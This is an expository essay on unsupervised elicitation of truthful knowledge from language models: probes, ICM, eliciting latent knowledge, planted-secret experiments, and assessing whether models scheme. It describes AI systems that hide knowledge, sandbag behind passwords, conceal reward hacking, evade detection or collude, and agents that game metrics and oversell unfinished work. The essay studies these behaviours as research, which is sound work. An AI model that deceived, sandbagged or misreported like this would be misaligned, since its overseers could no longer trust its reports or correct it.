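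In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the loss used in contrast-consistent search doesn't distinguish truth from any other yes/no property of the questions. If h is 1 for questions that have some property, such as mentioning an animal, and 0 for the rest, then a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so they also ran experiments.

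"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested probes trained without labels on prompts about film reviews, with the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. The probes were supposed to detect whether a review was positive, but their accuracy fell to 50%, and many detected the added word perfectly. In another experiment, the prompts stated what a character called Alice thought of each review, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's. The prompts also described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, which made her opinion unusually prominent. Still, the experiments suggest that the probes find whatever is most prominent in the activations, which may not be the truth.

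### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement, that a model should be able to predict each label from the others. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D).

Here yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, and P is the probability a pretrained model assigns to that label when its prompt contains all the other examples with their labels. The sum measures mutual predictability. If the model assigns each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.4, while probabilities of 0.6 give a sum of about −2.0. I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the sum and this count.

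For example, the model might have to label four claims about which of two actions is more harmless. Two claims compare lying with honesty, once in each direction, and the other two compare cheating on software tests with writing correct code. To be consistent, the two claims in each pair must get opposite labels. Once the model's prompt includes "honesty is more harmless than lying" with the label "true", the model can predict that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Reversing all four labels would also be consistent, but would score lower because the reversed labels fit the model's understanding of "harmless" badly.

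There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches as follows.

1. Label about eight examples at random and remove any contradictions.
2. Choose another example, favouring unlabelled ones that a logical rule connects to labelled ones. Sometimes return to an old example, so that early mistakes can be corrected.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
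4. If this contradicts another label, try every consistent combination for the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the new set if its score is higher than the old one's. If the score has dropped, keep the new set only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, then train the model on the final labels.

Keeping some lower-scoring sets of labels helps the search escape labels that support one another but are mostly wrong. With the researchers' settings, a set that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept at the start and about a 2% chance after 1,000 rounds.

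The table compares the accuracy of Llama 3 models trained on ICM's labels with that of models trained on supplied labels. The supplied labels came from the answer key, except in the task about replies, where one person had labelled each pair.

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
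| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

The blog task comes closest to the developer's problem. Each post has a definite author, but people guessed right only 60% of the time, so their labels would have been poor. ICM used none of their guesses and did almost as well as training on the answer key. The result for replies is weaker evidence about truth, because the answer key for that task was the majority opinion of four people.

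Wen and colleagues at first thought the results looked too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment with the labels removed from the files. They also built a task that ICM should fail, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing available to the model indicated this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.

They then used ICM to train a reward model for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with professional human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they don't show which assistant's answers were more often true.

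The logical rules often contributed little. Removing them lowered accuracy only moderately on the misconceptions, but they were essential on the replies, because without them the search almost always gave every example the same label. So most of ICM's success comes from what the pretrained model can already predict. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, showing that this kind of training succeeds when the pretrained model's predictions already closely match the process that produced the data.

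### Three stress tests

Developers need these methods most on data that differs from the usual benchmarks. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with three problematic properties that real data may well have. They tested contrast-consistent search, along with a related probe that follows the direction in which paired activations differ most and a prompting method that repeatedly labels examples using its own earlier labels. They chose the prompting method because it takes less computation than ICM and had similar accuracy in earlier work. They also trained a probe with correct labels on an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would work on harder questions. They used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

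Training for consistency without labels can pick up features more prominent than truth. An 8-billion-parameter model had to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from two options. When the prompt included a statement that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

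One test used political statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for accuracy and for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method still gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. Only some ensembles, which combine many probes, avoided this.

**Unbalanced data.** A developer looking for malicious code may have thousands of safe examples and hardly any malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands and measured how often a method rated a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons, and not on the unbalanced data, scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the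 smaller one.

Part of the trouble comes from subtracting averages. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" also removes the difference between true and false. The probes did get worse on mathematics when all the training solutions were correct. By the same reasoning, they should have failed when all the solutions were wrong, but they did at least as well as on balanced data, which surprised the researchers.

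The last dataset included questions without a definite answer. It mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value statements, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to write a matching question for each statement and to remove anything with an objective answer. A good method would give correct solutions very high truth scores, wrong solutions very low ones, and political statements scores in between.

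To measure this, they compared how widely the two kinds of scores spread:

relative confidence = ½Vₘ / [½Vₘ + ½Vₚ + ¼(μₘ − μₚ)²],

where Vₘ and Vₚ are the variances of the scores for mathematics and politics, and μₘ and μₚ are their averages. Suppose half the mathematics scores are 1 and half are −1. If every political statement scores 0, relative confidence is 100%. If the political scores are also split between 1 and −1, it is 50%, which means the method is as confident about gun rights as about arithmetic.

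With the 70-billion-parameter model, some methods ranked correct solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time, but every method's relative confidence was below 60%. If the two averages are equal, 60% means that the political scores spread about 82% as widely as the mathematical ones, so the methods showed little or no extra caution about the political value statements. Relative confidence can also be low because the averages differ, as happened with contrast-consistent search, which mainly separated mathematics from politics. The repeated prompting method, however, judged the mathematics well and was overconfident about the politics.

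The loss used in contrast-consistent search makes overconfidence likely, because it gives a probe a penalty of 0.25 for assigning "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.5 each. Burns and colleagues describe that penalty as requiring every statement to be either true or false, so a developer who uses it makes that assumption about every question in her dataset. The assumption is reasonable for the sums, but a philosopher who denies that value statements are true or false would reject it for the rest of the dataset.

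A probe trained on correct labels, with a target of 0.5 for political statements, did separate the two kinds of statement well. The model's activations therefore contained enough information to tell them apart, but somebody had to identify the political statements first. The dataset also made the distinction unusually obvious, since political statements look nothing like sums, whereas in practice unanswerable questions may look just like the others.

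Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined up to 256 probes, in the hope that some would track the truth, and gave each probe a positive or negative weight depending on whether it agreed with the majority so far. The other used labels from the easy number task, either to help train a single probe or to weight the ensemble. These changes helped with some of the distracting features, but none worked reliably across the three tests. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar activations and subtracting each group's average. This method made no appreciable difference when the prompts mentioned the professor.

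The tests didn't include ICM or any method that retrains the whole model, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so newer systems might do better. But a developer without an answer key might never find out whether they do, because a method that had learned political leaning instead of accuracy would still give confident, consistent answers.

### Arithmetic and the world

In some parts of mathematics, only one set of answers is consistent with the rules of calculation. Suppose a model labels "17 + 25 = 43" as true. Under the rules of addition, subtracting 1 from both the 25 and the 43 doesn't change whether the equation holds. Doing this 25 times gives 17 + 0 = 18, which contradicts the rule that adding 0 changes nothing. Any other wrong total would lead to a similar contradiction. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that a program can determine whether any statement about whole numbers is true, if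 the statement uses only addition, equality and logical words such as "every" and "or".

ICM doesn't enforce the rules of calculation. Its only logical constraint on the mathematics problems was that two different answers can't both be right, and a model can satisfy that while choosing the wrong one. If a developer enforced all the rules, she would be working out the answers herself, much as Lean's kernel checks a proof, and would no longer depend on the model's labels.

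Consistency no longer guarantees truth once statements can combine multiplication with "every" and "some", because Gödel's theorem then applies. If the axioms are consistent, they can't prove Gödel's true statement G, so adding its denial gives an account of arithmetic that is false but still consistent.

False but consistent accounts of the world are much easier to produce. In 2010, a model could have made three false claims that supported one another: that the Californian bacterium grew without phosphorus, that its DNA contained arsenic, and that the growth medium had too little phosphate to matter.

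Forecasts allow a more exact comparison, because probabilities must obey rules that a program can check before the outcome is known. For example, the chance that a bridge opens by September can't be lower than the chance that it opens by June. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the bridge opens by June and a 60% chance that it doesn't, though the two should add up to 100%. Whether or not the bridge opens by June, the model's total Brier penalty for the two forecasts will be 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Changing both forecasts to 50% lowers the penalty to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, so a program can improve the forecasts without any information about the bridge.

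But consistency helps very little. If the true chance is 90%, a model that outputs 90% and 10% has an expected penalty of 0.18, while one that outputs 10% and 90% has an expected penalty of 1.46, yet both pass the consistency check. Distinguishing them requires knowledge of the bridge or the outcome.

A defender of ICM could reply that logic doesn't have to exclude every false account. Pretrained models have learned from a huge amount of text by people who observed the world, so the true account may be the one whose parts a model predicts best. The 90.9% accuracy on common misconceptions supports this, since a model that repeated popular beliefs would have done badly there. But people had already corrected those misconceptions in writing, so the result is much weaker evidence about mistakes nobody has noticed yet.

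### Agreement between models

A developer can also compare one model's answers with another's. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is under a second model, the verifier. The verifier only reads the answer and gives a probability for each token. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the measure is 1/√(0.5 × 0.02) = 10, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give about 1.2. In one of the paper's examples, a model confidently but wrongly dates America's entry into the Second World War to 1942, and the verifier gives that year a low probability.

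The tests covered seven small models from five families, each with at most 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the verifier gave a wrong answer a lower probability than a right one 73% of the time. The answering model's own uncertainty identified the wrong answer 59% of the time. On school mathematics, the figures were 62% and 58%. Having the verifier solve the mathematics problems and comparing the answers worked far better, at about 90%, but takes more computing.

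On the multiple-choice questions, a verifier from a different family was useful even when it was no better than the model it checked, probably because the two made different mistakes. On trivia questions, a stronger verifier helped more. When two models of nearly equal ability had the same gaps in knowledge, the measure did worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana didn't test a weaker model checking a stronger one, which is the main concern in scalable oversight.

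As with two graders of proofs, agreement is less informative when the models share mistakes, and rewarding it can make the problem worse. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of a set of yes/no questions. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions (0.64 + 0.04), and about 94% of the answers they agree on are right. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every question, but only 80% of those answers are right. A developer who rewarded agreement would therefore give the higher reward to the pair with identical mistakes, even though an answer that pair agrees on is less likely to be right.

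Peer prediction is meant to use informed disagreement instead. Qiu, Carroll and Allen, in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, explain it with a puzzle about a small circle that rolls around a larger one with three times its radius. The small circle turns 4 times before it returns to its starting point, because going round the larger circle adds an extra turn, but most people say 3. The puzzle appeared in an American college entrance exam in 1982, and its author also got it wrong.

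Suppose Alice says 4 and predicts that Bob will say 3, while Bob says 3 and expects Alice to say the same. Only Alice's prediction is correct, so the method rates her as better informed. The judge doesn't need to know any geometry. The idea is that a better-informed person can work out what a less informed person would conclude, but not the other way round.

This requires everyone to be honest, start from the same assumptions and reason correctly from the evidence. Otherwise someone who believes the answer is 7, and knows that most people say 3, would also look better informed than Bob. Another problem is that a model rewarded for predicting others while being hard to predict can succeed by making its own answers random.

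Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding an answer for how much it helps a third model predict the others' answers. Under this scheme, a model has no incentive to reveal information that only it has, and all three could collude. A large and varied group of models would make both problems less likely, but the researchers regard this as a rule of thumb rather than a solution.

If the reward depends only on agreement, models can collude without planning to, because any rule they can all follow will earn it. They might always choose the shorter answer, for example, or reverse every answer about medicine. The researcher who suggested tying models to the truth with a few testable claims had this problem in mind, but he had not tested the remedy.

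How much a few tests would settle depends on how the claims are connected. Dividing 1,001 by 7 settles all three claims in the table above, because each of them determines the other two. A trial of one heart drug settles whatever follows from its result, but the models could still all give the same false account of an unrelated drug. If the models can distinguish the claims the developer can test, they can get the full reward by answering those truthfully and keeping their convention for the rest.

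## Facts that no available measurement settles

Some questions have a factual answer that the developer cannot determine with any of her instruments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this difficulty with a story about a diamond. The three wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems safe.

The diamond sits in a vault whose sensors and machinery are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system includes a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

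Some of those actions protect the diamond, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video looks just as good. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken it, the predictor would almost have to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The information is in the model, and eliciting latent knowledge means getting the model to report such information about things people can't observe.

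The obvious plan is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers can train it on incidents simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope it still answers correctly on complicated ones.

At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training perfectly. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

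| Incident | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief gives up | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | "No" | "No" |
| A thief rigs the camera, then takes the diamond | No | "No" | "Yes" |

More labels of the same kind can't separate the two reporters, because every label comes from someone who watched the video. Both reporters match the label when that person is right. They disagree only when the person has misjudged the video, and the wrong label then favours the human simulator, just as a shared false belief favoured the untruthful model in the example of 1,000 yes/no questions.

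In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. If a weather model gives sunshine a probability of 0.8 and answers "sunny" on a day that turns out overcast, its answer is honest but not truthful. They prove that under suitable conditions a capable enough model with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest, which is a reason to reward true answers during training.

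But rewarding true answers may not be enough. Even if all the evaluator's labels are right, a model that predicts her labels earns the same reward as one that predicts the truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the training method has no preference among models that do equally well in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If she makes mistakes in training that a model can learn, every model that earns the highest possible reward in all situations must be simulating her.

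The theorem about perfect labels rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it gives no probability for either outcome. Real training methods are more likely to produce some solutions than others, and the students in the weak-to-strong experiments often tended towards the correct answer. Much of the work on this problem therefore tries to make training more likely to produce the direct translator.

### Remedies and their counterexamples

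Christiano and colleagues search for a training method through a game. A builder proposes a method, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it produces a human simulator. One such world, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject the method. This standard is much stricter than asking what would usually work, so a rejected method may still be useful in practice.

A builder might start by improving the labels, having a person operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers and then label the footage herself. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an onlooker checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates this onlooker gets the label wrong, but one that simulates an onlooker who checks all 100 gets it right. That second reporter will still miss a theft that depends on a fact about transistors that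 no person knows.

AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than explaining it. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold might be far easier to train than one that can also explain to a biologist why they fold that way. The vault's AI could then stay ahead of even the best-taught people, and the reporter could simulate those people. Christiano and colleagues think debate has the same limitation, even if all its other problems can be solved.

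People could also try to adopt the predictor's picture of the world, but that picture may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. It might only record what is at each point in space, or use concepts that people lack. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes matching an AI's model of the world to a person's as the core difficulty.

Another approach keeps the labels unchanged and penalises the reporter for its internal complexity. A human simulator has to contain a description of how people reason, whereas a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so the penalty should favour the translator. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, so this works only while the predictor is small. Suppose the description of human reasoning takes 10 million parameters, and the dictionary takes one parameter for every 100 in the predictor. If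 the predictor has 100 million parameters, the dictionary takes 1 million and the penalty favours the translator. If the predictor has 10 billion, the dictionary takes 100 million and the penalty favours the human simulator.

A more specific penalty uses the order in which the predictor works things out. The developer penalises a reporter for reading the late stages, on the assumption that the human simulator needs the finished video while the translator needs only the earlier calculation about the diamond. This assumption fails if a careful thief rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has worked out that the camera is rigged, the human simulator can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, even before it is clear whether the thief will take it, so it doesn't need the video.

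In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and gave $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions to 56 of them, according to its *ELK prize results*. One winning idea concerned a thief who puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera. Each attempt takes half as long as the one before, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames and the video shows nothing odd. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is gone on the ninth and safe on the tenth. The developer could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state has hardly changed.

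This fails if the predictor stores its picture of the world as something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes its wording but reverses its meaning, so the honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that help a separate AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could send the other AI that information in code, through its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

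Many of these counterexamples depend on an extra assumption, such as that the predictor is gigantic or stores sentences, and nobody knows whether future models will satisfy it. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works in every case. The theorems from 2026 show that no method that depends only on a model's behaviour can guarantee honesty, which supports the interest in penalties that depend on the model's internals. Friedl and colleagues don't propose a solution of their own.

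### Experiments with planted secrets

To test whether a method reveals hidden knowledge, experimenters need to know what the model is hiding, so they usually plant the secret themselves. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues did this for measurement tampering, which means making the measurements look right without producing the outcome they are supposed to measure. Their *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) contains four text datasets, each with several measurements of whether some event happened. The task is to identify which cases with all-positive measurements are ones where the event really happened. The researchers' methods beat simple ones on most of the datasets but left plenty of room for improvement.

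In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes that read the models' activations could usually still find the right answer. By the researchers' measure, the best probe closed 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. These probes learned from correct labels, which contrast-consistent search does not use.

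*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a method of questioning a model instead of reading its activations. Researchers trained a model to switch to a second, honest persona when given a fixed string of text. They tried this on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit made-up flaws in its reward and to conceal doing so. The persona detected the concealed behaviour with 96% accuracy. When the researchers switched it on with no conversation to comment on and told it to talk about itself, it often listed the specific tricks the model had learned. They concede that the persona probably relies partly on shortcuts, because another model had generated its training examples.

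A model can also hide an ability. Experimenters can train one to solve certain problems only when the prompt contains a password. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), researchers recovered almost all of such a model's hidden performance by training it first on worked solutions annotated by a weaker model, then with the weaker model's judgements as rewards.

A secret that researchers train into a model over a few days may be easier to find than one that arises on its own. Cywiński and colleagues therefore recommend testing on censored language models, which really withhold information they have learned.

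*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way round the evaluator's limits. During training, the developer tells the model how good the oversight is in each case, from poor to excellent. Once the model is in use, she asks it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model will learn how answers change as oversight improves and extend the pattern beyond the best evaluator she has. But two patterns could fit the training data. As oversight improves, answers might get closer to the truth, or closer to what a better-informed person would believe. In the vault example, the two patterns give different answers whenever a theft depends on something no person could work out.

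### Whether the next model is scheming

The most important real case of this kind is whether a new AI system is scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. As with the diamond, the fact exists but nobody can test it directly, in this case because it would be too dangerous to put the system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens.

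Researchers therefore measure proxies that they hope are related to scheming. They test whether a new model answers honestly, probe its activations, try to provoke it into misbehaving, and run experiments on model organisms (models trained to have a known fault). Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the new model.

Bowkis and colleagues classify that judgement as a fuzzy task, using Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria of success and answers on which experts reliably agree, whereas fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria and competent experts may disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can tell whether there is a bus in a photograph, for instance, even though it is hard to define exactly what a bus looks like. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement on them is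 systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through a substance called the ether. They abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

Physics recovered because researchers could keep testing their ideas and discarding the bad ones. Developers can improve a model's capabilities in the same way, by training it, scoring it on a benchmark and adjusting the training. With scheming, they might see no clear sign of a mistake until after a dangerous model has been released.

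The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine would give AI agents a growing share of this research. Each generation of agents would help produce a safety assessment of the next, an estimate of the probability that it is not scheming. A model that passes would then help assess its successor. Even small error rates add up over many generations. If each assessment has a 2% chance of wrongly clearing a schemer, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

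Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argue that the assessments could still be badly wrong. Agents may make mistakes that reviewers are not used to looking for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. Agents may also invent their own measures of safety, and any flaw in a measure would carry over into all the later work that optimises for it.

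### Ten tests with a common flaw

An assessment can also be wrong when every study in it is sound. Suppose researchers run ten tests for scheming, and each test misses a schemer 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten tests miss is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten share a flaw that blinds them to scheming. For instance, they might all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. Then the chance that all ten miss is at least 5%.

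The difference has a large effect on what people should believe afterwards. Suppose that before testing they give a 10% chance that the model is a schemer, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. The model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is a schemer falls to about 1 in 90 million. With the possible shared flaw, it falls only to

(0.1 × 0.05)/(0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.0055,

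or about 1 in 180. Someone who wrongly treats the tests as independent underestimates the risk by a factor of nearly half a million, although no individual test result is wrong.

More tests of the same sort hardly help. If the tests were independent, using 20 instead of ten would cut a schemer's chance of passing them all to about one in a hundred trillion, but the shared flaw keeps the real figure at 5% or more. One further test that also misses 20% of schemers, but doesn't share the flaw, would cut the 5% to about 1%. It is therefore worth looking for a test that works differently, even if it is no more accurate than the others.

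Some shared flaws are easy to spot, such as two studies using the same technique. Others are harder to spot, such as those that come from the training all copies of an agent share or from the habits of the people who review their work. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of studies can be linked even when no two of them are. Suppose we toss two coins, and test A misses a schemer if the first lands heads, test B if the second does, and test C if the coins match. Each test misses half the time, and any two miss together a quarter of the time, just as independent tests would, so comparing the tests in pairs would not reveal a link. But all three miss together whenever both coins land heads, which is also a quarter of the time and twice as often as for independent tests.

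A human reviewer could reduce the number of links to consider by asking an agent to pick out the few studies that matter most, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement of which studies matter. Bowkis and colleagues think methods such as debate don't yet solve the problem either, because debate breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument and has no good way to recombine probabilities that depend on one another. It might help to draw a network of which evidence depends on which assumptions, as some engineers do when they assess the safety of other systems, but the network can include only the links that somebody has thought of.

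### Starting with research that people can check

Jan Leike was more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He reported that Anthropic's models had become much better behaved during 2025, as measured by a test in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. He called the test very imperfect but the best measure available. He also conceded that this was alignment "on easy mode", since people could still read and understand what the models did. His team had spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks, he said, but had made little progress.

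Leike thinks progress doesn't have to wait for a solution to those tasks, because researchers can already score several kinds of safety research. They can score weak-to-strong training by the performance gap recovered (PGR), and measure safeguards against a misbehaving model by having other models attack them. Agents could work on these first. People would only have to build a model that is as good at safety research as they are and that they trust to do it, rather than make a superintelligent system safe themselves. They could follow the model's work because it is in their own field. If the model was poor at picking interesting ideas, it could try many, keep the best results and replicate those many times.

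The automated weak-to-strong study partly supports his view. Its agents improved a measurable score far faster than people had, but they also tried to game it. A reader of Leike's post raised the deeper objection that researchers can always calculate a PGR, but the number may not reflect the problem they care about. A PGR also requires an answer key, and none exists for whether the next model is scheming. Developers can train a model organism to scheme and see which tests catch it, but a model that came to scheme on its own might do it differently.

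Joe Carlsmith, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made a similar case in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Much safety research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of judging. The rest is conceptual, and people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, which he considers a weak check. He would first automate the research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, such as computer-checked proofs, and have AI agents use that work to improve the tools for evaluating conceptual research, including scalable oversight and methods for detecting scheming.

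Carlsmith also considers an argument that people must already be able to judge such research. If human researchers could solve the problem without AI, they would have to be able to recognise a good solution of their own, so they should also be able to recognise one from an AI. He replies that people rarely judge a colleague's work on its content alone. They usually have good evidence that the colleague is trying to get things right, and they may have no such evidence about an AI. They would therefore have to rely more on evaluating the work itself.

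A published reply to Leike's post questions whether developers can keep the checkable work separate from fuzzy judgement. Even an agent that writes code for a well-defined experiment has to decide how to organise it, what to plot and which odd results to mention. These decisions run through the whole project, so checking them all would take too much work. Science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, but a field that relies on copies of one model, or on a few closely related ones, would lose that protection. The reply adds that models' judgement may get worse as they surpass human abilities, because they will have fewer human examples to learn from.

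Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern. He expects a period in which people still evaluate the important results and can prompt the models to avoid errors they notice. He also thinks most of the small decisions don't matter much. That is plausible for laying out a graph, but less so for choosing which odd results to mention, since reviewers can't follow up a result they never hear about. And if the reviewers have the same blind spot as the agents, their evaluation won't expose it.

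There is some evidence that current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who found in 2026 that AI systems oversell work they haven't finished. This is a particular problem for Leike's plan to have agents try many ideas and keep the best results, because selecting the most impressive reports also selects for overselling. Suppose 100 agents each test an idea that doesn't work, and 10 of them report a success anyway. If the developer keeps only the reported successes, all 10 will be false. Replication would expose them if the agents that repeat the experiments report honestly.

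Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how well agents handle fuzzy tasks by testing them on questions whose answers the testers know. The agents could continue real research projects that finished after their training data ends, or non-experts could use them to answer questions that experts can check. Such tests would at least measure how often the agents and their reviewers both get an answer wrong, but the same error rates might not apply to the question of scheming.

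### Hidden facts, vague concepts and questions of value

Suppose a developer asks whether her next model is safe enough to release. There are three reasons nobody can confirm the answer.

If the model clearly does or clearly doesn't pursue a secret objective, there is a fact about whether it is scheming, and the only obstacle is that people can't observe it. A better instrument could remove that obstacle. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about 1 degree from its calculated position. A reliable way of reading a model's objectives from its activations might similarly reveal whether it is scheming. Until such a method exists, the developer can treat people's judgements as imperfect measurements of something real and try to reduce their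 errors.

Vague concepts are another obstacle. Bowkis and colleagues count any covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective as scheming, while some other definitions also require the model to behave well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose a model secretly steers its users towards one brand of software but has no plans to gain power. It is a schemer only by the broad definition. If 60% of the evaluators use that definition and 40% use the narrow one, 60% of the labels will be "yes", even if everyone knows exactly what the model does. That figure reflects how the evaluators split over the definition, not the probability that the model is a schemer. More evidence won't change it, so the developer has to choose a definition before collecting labels.

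A task can be fuzzy without involving a vague concept in this sense. For example, whether a model guarding a diamond knows that it is gone can have a definite answer even if people find it hard to judge. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, so they limit their problem to clear cases, in which the model predicts the effects of a theft but denies that it happened. It is less clear what an honest answer would be if nothing in the model's picture of the world corresponds to a diamond. Friedl and colleagues set that case aside by assuming that people and the model describe the world with the same variables.

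Whether the model is "safe enough" is also a question of value. Suppose everyone agrees that the model has a 1% chance of being a schemer and that releasing it would speed up medical research. They may still disagree about whether to release it. A moral realist thinks the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a whole panel of evaluators could be mistaken about it, just as people watching the vault could be mistaken about the diamond. Others think there is no such fact, or that the answer depends on what people care about. No experiment will settle which of these views is right.

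If the developer rewards a model for agreeing with the panel's majority, the model will learn the panel's values. That may be what she wants, but she can't call the result true without assuming that realism is correct and that the panel is reliable. She can avoid much of the dispute by asking the model only to estimate the risk and leaving the decision to people. An estimate of 1% can be too high or too low, whatever anyone thinks about ethics. If she asks only whether to release the model and disagrees with the reply, she can't tell whether it reflects a different estimate of the risk or a different view of how much risk to accept.
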